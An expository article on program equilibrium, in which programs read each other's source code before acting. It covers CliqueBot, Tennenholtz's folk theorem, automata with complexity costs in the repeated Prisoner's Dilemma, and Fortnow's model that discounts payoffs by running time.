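# Program equilibrium when computation time has a price

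## Programs that read each other, and ways to charge them for time

Program equilibrium is a concept in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what several people choose. It applies to games in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other players' programs before choosing an action. Moshe Tennenholtz, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, introduced the term in 2004, but the idea goes back to the 1980s. Program equilibrium is best known for showing that two selfish players can cooperate in a game they play only once, where ordinary theory predicts they will not.

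Tennenholtz's theory treats computation as free, including the reading and comparing that programs do. But programs take time to run, and if that time has a price, a player might do better with a quicker program that skips the reading. Whether the cooperative equilibria survive then depends on what the programs compute and how their time is priced.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed such puzzles at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story of two prisoners. Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), with Row's payoff first.

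| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because if Column cooperates, Row can get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. An outcome in which only one player cooperates is not an equilibrium either, because the cooperator gets 0 and could get 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, since a player who switches to cooperating gets 0 instead of 1.

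A player gets exactly one unit more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does (3 against 2, or 1 against 0), so randomising between the two gives a lower expected payoff than always defecting. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, which Howard considers the most powerful argument for defecting. Both players defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 2 they would each get if they both cooperated.

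### The program game

A program game can be built on any game, called the base game. Each player submits a program, and a computer runs each program with the source code of all the programs as input. Each program outputs an action in the base game, or a probability for each possible action, and the players receive the base game's payoffs for those actions. Play in the base game is still simultaneous because a program receives the other programs' source code but not their final actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that no player gains by submitting a different program.

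Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) uses the example of two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, suggest that the programs could also represent smart contracts, institutions with transparent rules, or AI agents whose source code other agents can inspect.

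The simplest programs ignore what they receive. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium, since a player facing DefectBot can get a payoff of at most 1. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium in the program game, which also adds others. These are possible because the dominance argument holds the other player's action fixed, while in a program game that action can depend on which program one submits.

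### CliqueBot

At least three people independently arrived at a program that uses this dependence. The program cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. R. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 article, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions". Howard published it in 1988, and learned of McAfee's article just before his own went to print. Tennenholtz presented it again in 2004, along with a general theory. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with the concept and Tennenholtz with its further formalisation. The name CliqueBot comes from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014).

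Two CliqueBots form an equilibrium with a payoff of 2 each, for the following reasons.

1. If both players submit CliqueBot, each program finds that the two texts match. Both cooperate, and each player gets 2.
2. Suppose Column submits some other program instead. Row's CliqueBot finds a difference and defects, whatever the new program is.
3. Column's new program now faces a defector. It gets 1 if it defects, 0 if it cooperates, and something in between if it randomises.
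4. Column has therefore exchanged 2 for at most 1. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for Row.

CliqueBot also does well in a mixed population. Howard imagined a tournament with five copies of DefectBot and five of his own version of CliqueBot, called MIRROR, in which every copy plays every other copy once. Each DefectBot scores 1 point in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each MIRROR scores 2 points against each of the other four MIRRORs and 1 against each of the five DefectBots, for a total of 13.

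A program can recognise itself, even though its text cannot contain a complete copy of itself and anything more. Howard's solution is a program in two parts, the second of which is the first in quotation marks. The first part checks that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks. Only the program itself passes both checks. Howard printed a working version in 37 lines of BASIC. Tennenholtz avoids the difficulty by giving his programming language a built-in term for the program's own text.

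### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Programs of this sort can support other outcomes besides mutual cooperation. In game theory, folk theorems show that when the same players play a game repeatedly, almost any reasonable outcome can be an equilibrium, because the players can punish anyone who departs from it. Tennenholtz proved a counterpart for games played once: the payoffs that can arise in program equilibria are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational.

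Payoffs are feasible if the players can obtain them, on average, by randomising independently of each other. They are individually rational if every player gets at least their punishment payoff, the most that the player can still get when the others do their worst. Tennenholtz uses the mixed minimax version, in which the punishers may randomise. For player 1 in a two-player game it is

v₁ = min over s₂ of ( max over a₁ of u₁(a₁, s₂) ),

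where s₂ ranges over player 2's randomised strategies, a₁ over player 1's actions, and u₁ is player 1's expected payoff. The permission to randomise can matter a good deal. Suppose player 1 gets 1 for matching player 2's choice of heads or tails, and 0 otherwise. A punisher who tosses a coin holds player 1 down to ½, but if the punisher has to fix one side and player 1 replies to it, player 1 gets 1.

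In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, let Row cooperate with probability p and Column with probability q. Row's expected payoff is 1 − p + 2q, and Column's is 1 − q + 2p. Column punishes Row most harshly by setting q = 0, and Row's best reply is p = 0, so Row's punishment payoff is 1. Column's is also 1. The theorem therefore covers every pair of probabilities that gives both players at least 1. For example, there is a program equilibrium in which Row always cooperates and Column cooperates with probability 3/4, giving Row 1.5 and Column 2.25.

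The proof extends the CliqueBot idea. Both players submit the same text, which lists each player's part in the agreed outcome and the strategy that punishes each player. If the opponent's text matches its own, the program plays its player's part. Otherwise it plays the punishment. In the lopsided example, if Row submits a different text, Column's program defects and Row gets at most 1 instead of 1.5. With more than two players, the program checks the others one at a time and punishes the one whose text differs.

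No program equilibrium can give a player less than the punishment payoff, because the player could do better by switching to a program that guarantees that payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, DefectBot gets at least 1 against any opponent.

The theorem covers only players who randomise separately. They cannot, for example, toss a shared coin and agree that Row cooperates on heads and Column on tails. This makes no difference for the payoffs above, where a shared coin and two separate coins (p = q = ½) both give each player 1.5 on average. In other games, a shared coin can produce average payoffs that separate coins cannot.

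### Why Tennenholtz excluded loops

The programs in the folk theorem only compare texts. A more natural plan is to run the opponent's program and respond to what it does, but Howard saw that this fails when both players adopt it. Row's program starts a copy of Column's program and waits for its answer. That copy starts a copy of Row's program, which starts another copy of Column's, and so on. No copy ever returns an answer, so neither program outputs an action, and the payoff table has no entry for a player who never acts.

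Tennenholtz rules this out through the programming language. His programs can store values, compare two items for equality, branch with IF, THEN and ELSE, and play an action, which ends the program. They have no loops and cannot run another program, so they always halt. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, explains the restriction as a way to avoid the infinite regress. Tennenholtz would also accept a richer language if every program were certain to reach an action whatever the other programs are. Running the opponent's program breaks that condition, because the opponent's program might never finish.

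The restriction simplifies the theory but severely limits what the programs can do. A loop-free program can detect that two texts differ, but it cannot work out what the differing text would do. Other approaches do not limit the language this way. Fortnow admits every program and lets running time reduce the payoff. Cooper and colleagues leave payoffs undefined when programs fail to halt, and test for an equilibrium using only alternative programs that halt against the others.

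### Two kinds of test

Programs that make their cooperation conditional use one of two kinds of test. An identity check tests whether the opponent's source code is the same text as a given program:

`if opponent_text == given_text then C else D`

CliqueBot checks whether its opponent's text matches its own, but a program could check for a different text. Howard points out that one could write two programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other although neither recognises a copy of itself.

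Identity checks are too literal. Adding a few spaces to a line of CliqueBot produces a different program, and the two defect against each other. Howard foresaw a population of nearly identical types that cooperate only within their own type. He suggested comparing only the subroutine that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that programs could differ elsewhere. A program could also store a list of acceptable texts, but Barasz and colleagues object that someone still has to choose the cooperators in advance.

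A behavioural check tests what the opponent's program does, whatever its text:

`if opponent_program(my_text) == C then C else D`

Taken literally, this line produces the endless regress when two copies of it meet. There are two main ways to avoid this. FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues analyse, searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates, without running the opponent's program. The program in Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), now usually called ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the opponent's program, so the chain of copies eventually ends.

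DefectBot needs almost no steps. An identity check needs at most one pass through the text and can stop at the first character that differs. The work in a behavioural check depends on how long the opponent's program runs or how long the proof is, and even a short program can run for a very long time.

### Four ways to count computation

The literature has several ways of making these differences count. Below, u is a player's payoff from the table, and t is the number of steps the player's program runs, including any it uses to run a copy of the opponent's program.

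When computation time is discounted, a player whose program takes t steps to earn a payoff u receives δᵗu, where δ is slightly below 1. Fortnow takes the idea from economics, where a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today, and suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹² for the computers of 2008. At that rate, a billion steps reduce a payoff of 2 to about 1.998, and a trillion steps reduce it to about 0.74, which is less than the players would get from defecting at once. Discounting could matter because every step saved slightly raises a positive payoff, while a player who is going to get 0 loses nothing by running on.

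A fee is an amount subtracted from the payoff, and its size does not depend on the stakes. It can be a modelling fee m for each level of reasoning about the opponent, so that k levels leave u − km, or a simulation price c for running the opponent's program once, which leaves u − c. Adding 10 to every payoff would make no difference to a player who pays a fee, whereas a player with discounted payoffs would lose more from each step. Because a fee is charged as a lump, it may exceed anything the player could gain by checking the opponent's program when the stakes are small.

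A hard limit caps the number of steps or the length of a proof, with no charge below the cap. To stop the regress, Howard proposed requiring every program to answer within a specified time. Barasz and colleagues describe a version of FairBot that searches only proofs up to a length N. Fortnow objects that a hard limit makes a solution in one hour perfectly good and a solution in 61 minutes worthless, which is not how people value time. Some checks need more than the cap allows, so a great deal could depend on what a program does when time runs out. Howard also considered programs that set their own limit. They run the opponent's program for N steps, copy its action if it has finished, and defect if it has not. A program with a larger N can then predict the moves of programs with smaller ones, and there is no largest N.

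The mildest charge for time is a tie-break. A player prefers the program with the higher payoff however long it runs, and if two programs have the same payoff, prefers the one that takes fewer steps. A payoff of 2 after a trillion steps thus beats a payoff of 1.99 after one step. Even this charge could matter, because it gives a player a reason they would otherwise lack to remove a check that never affects the payoff.

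## Repeated games played by automata: what a charge for size removed (1985 to 1992)

Game theorists penalized complexity long before Tennenholtz described program games. From the mid-1980s they studied players who choose a simple machine to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for them over many rounds, and they measured a machine's complexity by its size. Cooperation in a repeated game rests on a threat to punish defectors, and a machine needs extra parts to carry out that threat. If size carries any penalty, even if it only decides between machines that earn the same payoff, players have a reason to leave those parts out.

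### How a machine plays a repeated game

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies an action, C or D, and the next state for each action the opponent might take. In every round, each machine plays the action of its current state and then moves to its next state. The size of an automaton is its number of states.

Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives these examples:

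- Always-cooperate has a single state, which plays C and never changes.
- Tit-for-tat has a C-state and a D-state, and starts in the C-state. After each round it moves to the C-state if the opponent cooperated and to the D-state if the opponent defected.
- Grim trigger has the same two states and also starts in the C-state. It stays there until the opponent defects, then moves to the D-state and never leaves it.

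Two finite machines must eventually return to a pair of states they have already been in, and from then on they repeat the same cycle of rounds. Rubinstein's game has infinitely many rounds, and a player's payoff is the average over the cycle, so the rounds before the cycle starts do not affect the payoff.

If size doesn't reduce a player's payoff, the folk theorem holds for these machines. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as before, the equilibrium averages include every pair of rational numbers in the four-sided region with corners (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5). For example, Row averages 2.5 and Column averages 1 if Column always cooperates while Row alternates between cooperating and defecting.

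### Neyman's cap on size

Abraham Neyman, a mathematician at the Hebrew University, used automata to study games with a known last round. Suppose two players play the prisoners' dilemma exactly 100 times. Defecting in round 100 is safe because no later round remains to punish it in. Both players therefore defect in round 100 whatever happened before, which makes defecting in round 99 safe too, and so on back to round 1. In every equilibrium both players defect throughout, although people in experiments often cooperate. In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Neyman (1985) showed that cooperation becomes possible if the complexity of the players' strategies is limited, even if the limit is very large.

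A simple case shows why a cap can help. If both players submit grim trigger for 100 rounds, each gets 200 in total. If Row instead defects for the first time in round t, Row gets 2 in each earlier round, 3 in round t and 1 in each later round, a total of t + 101. This exceeds 200 only if t = 100. But Column's machine plays C in every round up to then, so Row's machine has to count the rounds itself. A machine that plays C for 99 rounds and then D needs 100 different states, because if it returned to an earlier state it would repeat the same cycle of C forever. With any cap from 2 to 99 states, Row cannot submit such a machine, so the two grim triggers are an equilibrium.

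Neyman's later *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* covers machines large enough to count to the last round. Suppose the game lasts at least n rounds and each player's cap on states is at least n. If one of the two caps grows more slowly than exponentially in n, the equilibrium payoffs approach the full set of feasible and individually rational payoffs as n increases.

Caps can also change the punishment payoff. In the earlier game of matching heads or tails, a coin-tossing opponent holds player 1 to ½. In the survey chapter *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman proves that if player 1 has n states and player 2's cap grows faster than 2ⁿ, player 2 can hold player 1 close to 0. The larger machine can try out possible patterns of play until one fits player 1's machine, and then mismatch player 1's choice in every round. Elchanan Ben-Porath had earlier proved, in a theorem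 Neyman reproduces, that this advantage disappears if player 2's cap grows more slowly than exponentially. Caps don't change the punishment payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the harshest punishment, always-defect, needs only one state.

### Rubinstein's charge for each state

Rubinstein charges each player a small fee in every round for each state in the player's machine, whether or not the machine uses it, and sets no cap on the number of states. He then takes the fee to be vanishingly small, so that players prefer the machine with fewer states only when choosing between machines with the same average payoff.

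Even this removes the standard cooperative equilibrium.

1. Suppose both players submit grim trigger. Both machines cooperate in every round, each player gets 2, and neither machine ever enters its D-state.
2. Row can delete the D-state and submit always-cooperate. Play does not change, so Row still gets 2, now with one state instead of two. Row prefers this.
3. Column now faces a machine that cooperates whatever happens. If Column submits always-defect, Column gets 3 in every round, also with one state.
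4. Row now gets 0 and does better with always-defect, which gives 1. Two always-defect machines are an equilibrium, since no machine averages more than 1 against always-defect and no machine has fewer than one state.

Two copies of tit-for-tat fail to be an equilibrium for the same reason. In equilibrium, each player must therefore use every state it keeps at some point in the game. Rubinstein compared this to social institutions and human abilities, which decay or disappear when people do not use them regularly.

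Threats are still possible if a machine carries them out with states it uses anyway. Suppose Row's machine starts in a D-state, moves to a C-state if Column cooperates, and otherwise stays where it is. From the C-state it always returns to the D-state. Column's machine is the same but starts in the C-state. The two machines take turns defecting, and each player averages 1.5. The D-state earns Row 3 when it is Row's turn to defect, and it also punishes Column for not cooperating in that round, because Row's machine keeps defecting until Column cooperates. Column cannot gain by dropping a state, because either one-state machine would average only 1. Always-defect would earn 1 every round, and always-cooperate would earn 0 and 2 in alternation.

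Rubinstein requires a player's machine to be the best choice in every round, as well as at the start. Under this condition, which he calls semi-perfect equilibrium, the players cannot both cooperate in every round. With the payoffs used here, his theorem leaves two possibilities. Either both players defect throughout and get 1, or their average payoffs lie on the straight line between (3, 0) and (0, 3), with both above 1. The players reach such points by taking turns defecting while the other cooperates. For instance, if Row defects alone in three rounds out of five and Column in the other two, Row averages 1.8 and Column 1.2.

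A cycle that mixes rounds of mutual cooperation with rounds of mutual defection is not an equilibrium either. Every state belongs to the cycle, so the only possible punishment is to jump to a different point in it. Rubinstein proves that in some cooperative round a player always gains by defecting, despite the jump.

### Which payoffs remain

Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, kept the charge for states but asked only for a Nash equilibrium, in which players choose their machines once. Cooperation then returns, provided that the machines use their threats at the start. The following three-state machine does this:

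- State 1 plays D. It leads to state 2 if the opponent defects, and otherwise the machine stays in state 1.
- State 2 plays D. It leads to state 3 if the opponent defects, and back to state 1 otherwise.
- State 3 plays C. The machine stays there as long as the opponent cooperates, and returns to state 1 if the opponent defects.

Two copies defect against each other twice and then cooperate forever, so each player averages 2. A player who defects in state 3 gets 3 once, then gets 1 or less for at least two rounds before the other machine cooperates again, which brings the average below 2. A smaller machine cannot defect twice and then cooperate steadily, because the opponent defects in both opening rounds and the machine needs separate states to tell the rounds apart. With these payoffs, both opening defections are necessary because always-defect would alternate between 1 and 3 against a machine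 with only one, which also averages 2, and would need only one state.

The pair fails Rubinstein's stricter test because, after the two opening rounds, each player would like to drop states 1 and 2, which the machine will not use again.

Opening threats do not restore the whole folk theorem, because of two structural facts about equilibrium. The first is that both machines have the same number of states. A player who knows the opponent's machine can always find a best reply with no more states than it has, since the best action in any round depends only on the current state of the opponent's machine.

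The second is that the players change their actions in the same rounds. If Row changes action and Column does not, Column may be charged for a state that only counts rounds, and could use Row's change of action to keep track of the round instead. Suppose the players agree on a three-round cycle in which Column always cooperates and Row cooperates twice and then defects. Row averages 7/3 and Column 4/3, both above 1. But Column's machine plays C in every round, so Column can replace it with always-cooperate without changing the play. Row then does best to defect in every round.

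When each player has two actions, players who change actions together can only move between opposite corners of the payoff table. A cycle therefore contains only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, or only rounds in which exactly one player defects. Rubinstein and Abreu prove that all equilibrium payoffs lie on one of the table's two diagonals, and that the payoffs on the main diagonal are always attainable. Because the machines repeat a finite cycle, the average payoffs are fractions.

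| Charge for states | Average payoffs possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma (Row, Column) |
|---|---|
| None | The whole region with corners (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5) |
| Tie-break, with machines chosen once | The line from (1, 1) to (2, 2), and the part of the line from (3, 0) to (0, 3) where both players get more than 1 |
| Tie-break, with machines best in every round | The point (1, 1), and the same part of the line from (3, 0) to (0, 3) |

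An average of exactly 1 is impossible on the second diagonal because always-defect guarantees 1 with a single state. When size is free, the equilibrium payoffs fill an area, but even a tiny price shrinks them to two line segments, a change the paper calls a "striking discontinuity". The remaining payoffs include those from mutual cooperation and permanent defection.

### Which machines would spread

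Binmore and Samuelson (1991), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, a working paper that appeared in a journal the following year, tried to rule out permanent defection by treating the machines as an evolving population. A machine is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, a small group of newcomers with a different machine cannot spread. How the newcomers fare can depend on when size enters the comparison. Volij (2001), in *In defense of DEFECT*, sets out the two orders:

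- The standard definition compares the machines' payoffs against the residents, then their sizes, and then their payoffs against the newcomers.
- Binmore and Samuelson's modified definition compares payoffs against the residents, then payoffs against the newcomers, and then sizes.

Suppose the residents all use always-defect and the newcomers use grim trigger. Against the residents, both machines average 1, since grim trigger loses only the first round. Against the newcomers, always-defect averages 1 and grim trigger averages 2. The newcomers therefore spread under the modified definition, but the standard definition compares size before payoffs against the newcomers, so always-defect wins because it has one state and grim trigger has two.

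Grim trigger is not stable under the modified definition either, because always-cooperate is smaller and does just as well against both grim trigger and itself. The three-state machine above is stable, because any machine that averages 2 against it needs at least three states. Binmore and Samuelson find that a population made up entirely of TAT-FOR-TIT machines, which also open by defecting, can maintain itself. They conclude that only utilitarian outcomes, the ones with the highest total payoff, can last, even in populations that mix several machines. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this means cooperation in almost every round.

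Volij shows that the standard definition leads to the opposite conclusion, with always-defect as the only stable machine. Any larger machine that is in equilibrium with itself has a variant of the same size that goes through the same states but ignores the opponent's moves. The variant plays exactly as the original does, both against the original and against itself, so the original cannot drive it out. Always-defect can then exploit the variant.

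He also objects that the modified definition implies odd preferences. A player in a uniform population would choose a smaller machine that earns the same, but an arbitrarily small share of newcomers can reverse that choice. As a result, a machine can be stable in the modified sense without being a Nash equilibrium.

The disagreement comes down to whether the charge per state is smaller than the share of newcomers in the population. If each state lowers an automaton's payoff by a small amount s, and newcomers make up a share ε of the population, grim trigger earns 1 + ε on average before the charge, compared with 1 for always-defect. Its one extra state lowers its payoff by s, so it spreads if ε is larger than s. Binmore and Samuelson's definition suits a world in which s is almost zero and newcomers arrive often enough to matter. Neither definition is clearly right without some idea of the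 sizes of s and ε.

Cooper (1996), in *Supergames played by finite automata with finite costs of complexity*, gave each state a small positive cost instead of using a tie-break. Binmore and Samuelson had found a unique outcome, but Cooper proved a folk theorem in which any average payoff between mutual defection and mutual cooperation is approximately possible. He requires only neutral stability, under which newcomers do no better than the residents. Volij attributes the difference in results to this stability concept, because neutral stability also gives a folk theorem with a tie-break.

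### What a count of states leaves out

An automaton changes state once per round whether it has two states or a hundred, so its running time does not depend on its number of states. A punishment state that is never used adds to a machine's size but takes no time. *Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information* (1996) describes simulations in which machines evolved cooperation from a mostly defecting population. A penalty on size destroyed the cooperation, but a penalty on how often a machine switched states did not. Some researchers of the period used Turing machines, a model of general-purpose computers, but Fortnow and Santhanam note in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (2009) that this work also measured size instead of time. Later models, such as the one in Halpern and Pass's *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), can charge for size or time.

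Counting only states also means that players are not charged for watching the opponent. In state 3 of the three-state machine, the rule for what to do after a defection is never used. If players were also charged for each separate rule of this kind, either player could replace this one with "stay in state 3" and avoid the charge. The opponent could then defect without consequence from the third round on.

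Lastly, these machines respond only to the opponent's past moves. A player can delete grim trigger's punishment state without the opponent noticing, so a charge for size breaks up a pair of grim triggers. Two CliqueBots never use their defect branches against each other either, but a player who deletes that branch changes the program's text, and the opponent's CliqueBot then defects. A charge for program length therefore does not break up two CliqueBots in the same way. Programs that check behaviour are less protected. FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, so a player facing FairBot can drop the check and keep the opponent's cooperation.

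*Program equilibria and complexity* (Vartiainen, 2007) combines the two approaches in a model where automata read each other's descriptions and players are charged for size. Without the charge, the heads-or-tails game has no equilibrium, because for any finite set of machines there is another that reads and beats them all. If the charge grows without limit as size increases, only finitely many machines are worth submitting, and an equilibrium exists.

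## Fortnow's model of 2008: payoffs discounted by running time

The automata models penalized players for a machine's states, whether or not the machine ever used them. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist then at Northwestern University, instead penalized them for the steps that a program actually runs. He sketched the idea in an August 2008 blog post, *Discounted Time*, and admitted there that he was not sure what to do with it. By December he had applied it to a program game in which players may submit any program, including programs with loops. He published this work in the proceedings of a conference at Stanford in July 2009.

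### The rules

The base game has two players, finitely many actions for each, and no negative payoffs. Each player submits a Turing machine or, equivalently, a program in a language such as C or BASIC that runs on a computer with unlimited memory. Each program receives its own source code and its opponent's, and may run for any number of steps. A program fails to act if it runs forever or outputs something that is not an action.

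The payoffs are as follows:

- If both programs act, each player gets δᵗ times the payoff in the table, where t is the number of steps that the player's own program took.
- If neither program acts, both players get 0.
- If only one program acts, the player whose program failed gets 0. The other player gets the best payoff that their action could have earned against any action of the opponent, again multiplied by δᵗ.

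If Column's program runs forever in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row gets almost 3 from a quick program that defects and almost 2 from a quick one that cooperates.

Each player's payoff is discounted only by their own program's running time. Fortnow did not want to punish one player because the other's program was slow or never stopped. Fortnow and Santhanam add that a player who finishes early can use the remaining time for something else. According to Fortnow, the results also hold if both payoffs are discounted by the sum of the two running times or by the longer of the two, or if a player whose opponent never acts gets the worst payoff for their action instead of the best.

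Players may randomise when they choose which program to submit, but the programs themselves are deterministic. In Tennenholtz's model, by contrast, each player chooses one program, and the programs can randomise. A deterministic program does the same thing every time it runs on the same input, so if Row's program runs Column's program on the same two texts, the result is the action that Column's program will take.

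### What happens to endless loops

Tennenholtz's payoff table had no entry for a player who never acts, and discounting supplies one. As t grows, δᵗ falls towards 0, so a program that never acts gets the limiting payoff, 0.

If two programs each run the other and copy its action, neither halts, and both players now get 0. If Row submitted DefectBot instead, Column's program would run it, copy its defection and halt, and Row would get 1, less a tiny discount. Players therefore have a reason to avoid programs that cause an endless regress, so no rule has to forbid them.

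Payoffs must not be negative, because discounting shrinks losses as well as gains. A player who faces a payoff of −1 gets closer to 0 by delaying, and gets exactly 0 by never acting. Fortnow and Santhanam expect such players to procrastinate. If the Prisoner's Dilemma is stated as years in prison, a constant must first be added to every payoff, and the size of the constant affects how much computation the players will tolerate.

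### The theorem

Fortnow's main result, Theorem 3, is a folk theorem for correlated play, meaning any probability distribution over pairs of actions, including those that would normally require a shared coin. It assumes that no payoff in the game is negative and that each player has some outcome that gives them more than their punishment payoff. For any correlated play that gives both players at least their punishment payoffs, and any ε > 0, there is a δ < 1 for which the program game has a Nash equilibrium where each player's expected payoff is within ε of their payoff from that correlated play. The proof also works for every larger δ.

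The margin ε applies to the payoffs, not to the players' incentives, so in equilibrium no player can gain anything by switching programs. The payoffs fall slightly short of the target because the programs take time to run. Some targets are also impossible to hit exactly, since there are more probability distributions than programs to generate them.

Fortnow calls the condition about better outcomes a non-empty interior. The condition is needed because the equilibrium programs spend time checking, and a player who could get no more than the punishment payoff would gain nothing by doing so. He gives an example of a game where the theorem fails for this reason.

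Fortnow's condition, as worded, is slightly weaker than what his proof uses. The proof needs a correlated play that gives both players more than their punishment payoffs at once, whereas the condition only requires that each player can exceed theirs in some outcome. Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma gave 1 each for mutual cooperation and 1.5 to a lone defector, with the other payoffs unchanged. Each player's punishment payoff is 1, and each could get 1.5, so the condition holds. But the two payoffs never add up to more than 2, so the players cannot both get more than 1. The theorem's conclusion still holds in this game, because two DefectBots are an equilibrium that gives each player almost 1, but Fortnow's proof does not establish it.

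### The equilibrium programs

The players first need a table that turns random bit strings into actions. They choose a length n and assign each of the 2ⁿ strings to a pair of actions, so that the share of strings assigned to each pair matches its probability in the target. For instance, if Row should always cooperate and Column should cooperate three times out of four, two bits are enough. The strings 00, 01 and 10 stand for mutual cooperation, and 11 means that Row cooperates and Column defects.

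Each player then picks a string of n bits at random, writes it into the program, and submits the program. In outline, both players' programs look like this:

```
1  if opponent_text is not the agreed text:
2      a = opponent_program(text_1, text_2)
3      play the action that gives the opponent least against a
4  else:
5      s = my_string XOR opponent_string
6      play my part of the pair that the table assigns to s
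```

Line 1 is an identity check, like the one in CliqueBot. It compares everything except the opponent's random string, which the opponent is free to choose.

Line 2 applies only if the opponent has submitted a different text. The program then runs the opponent's program to completion on its actual inputs to determine which action it will take.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the punishment in line 3 is always to defect, since defecting lowers the opponent's payoff by 2 units whatever the opponent does. CliqueBot therefore needs no simulation and is also an equilibrium program in Fortnow's game. Simulation matters in games where the harshest reply depends on the opponent's action.

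Lines 4 to 6 apply when the texts match. XOR (exclusive-or) compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where the bits are equal and 1 where they differ. Row's string 01 and Column's string 11 combine to 10. Both programs compute the same combined string, look it up in the same table, and play their own parts of the pair listed there.

### How the players share a coin

The exclusive-or lets the players correlate their actions without a mediator to toss a coin for them. A game in *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows why they would want to. Two players each choose to fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither fights, both get 0.

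With separate coins, the players sometimes both fight or both relinquish, so the best equal payoff is 3.125 each, which they get if each fights with probability 5/8. A shared coin that decides which player fights gives them an average of 5 each.

The players can decide who fights by each writing one bit, 0 or 1, into their program. If the bits are equal, Row fights and Column relinquishes, and if they differ, the roles are reversed. If Row picks its bit by tossing a fair coin, Column's bit will equal it half the time whichever bit Column picks, so Column cannot improve the odds. The same holds for Row if Column tosses a fair coin. Game theorists call this procedure a jointly controlled lottery.

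Column would like to see Row's bit before choosing, but cannot because the players submit their programs simultaneously. Column's program can read Row's bit, but a program that used it to pick a favourable bit for Column would have a different text, and Row's program would punish it.

Because payoffs are discounted by running time, the programs must also take equally long whatever the strings are, and Fortnow's proof relies on this. If a program ran one step faster with a 0 than with a 1, each player would prefer to write a 0. The bits would then always be equal, and Row would always fight.

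The lottery itself takes very little running time. Each extra bit doubles the precision of the probabilities, so 20 bits are enough to set them to within about one in a million.

### Why neither player departs

Suppose Row submits the agreed program and Column considers something else. If Column keeps the agreed text but picks the string in a different way, nothing changes, because Row's random string already makes the combined string uniformly random. If Column submits a different text, Row's program runs it, and there are two possible results:

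- Column's program never acts, and Column gets 0.
- Column's program acts, and Row's program plays the reply that is worst for Column. Column gets at most the punishment payoff.

If Column tries to avoid the punishment by submitting a program that runs Row's program and responds to it, the endless regress starts and Column gets 0. The regress that Tennenholtz had to ban is therefore part of the punishment here.

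Column also cannot gain by getting Row's program stuck. A player whose opponent never acts gets the best payoff for their action, but Row's program only waits for Column's program to finish, so if Column's program acts, Row's acts soon afterwards.

Row may suffer from carrying out the threat. If Column's program takes a trillion steps to act, Row's takes at least as many, and if Column's program never acts, both players get 0. The equilibrium still holds, because a Nash equilibrium only requires each player's program to be a best reply to the program the other actually submits. In equilibrium neither program reaches line 2.

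### How long the check can take

In the proof, Fortnow picks the target first, then the programs, and δ last. However long the programs take, some δ is close enough to 1 to make the delay negligible. If they take a million steps and the target is mutual cooperation with a margin of 0.01, any δ above about 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁹ is enough. But players whose computer and patience are already given cannot choose δ. They need to know how many steps the programs can take at that δ and still be in equilibrium.

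The answer follows from comparing two payoffs. Let β be a player's payoff in equilibrium before discounting, and α the punishment payoff.

1. A player who submits the agreed program gets δᵗβ, where t is the number of steps it takes.
2. A player who submits anything else gets at most α, and can get nearly that much with a program that acts almost at once.
3. The equilibrium therefore survives if δᵗβ is greater than α.
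4. Taking logarithms, this means that t must be less than ln(β/α) / (−ln δ). When δ is close to 1, this is almost exactly ln(β/α) / (1 − δ).

For mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, β is 2 and α is 1. With Fortnow's suggested δ of 1 − 10⁻¹², the limit is 10¹² × ln 2, or about 6.9 × 10¹¹ steps.

An identity check falls far short of this. A single-tape Turing machine has to move back and forth between the two texts to compare them, so a program of a thousand characters might need on the order of a million steps. That would reduce each player's payoff from 2 to 1.999998, a loss of about two millionths of a unit, while a player who abandons the check can expect to lose about a whole unit.

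The limit depends on the ratio of the two payoffs, so it is lower for players whose share of the agreement is small:

| A player's payoff before discounting | Most steps at δ = 1 − 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|
| 2.25 | 8.1 × 10¹¹ |
| 2 | 6.9 × 10¹¹ |
| 1.5 | 4.1 × 10¹¹ |
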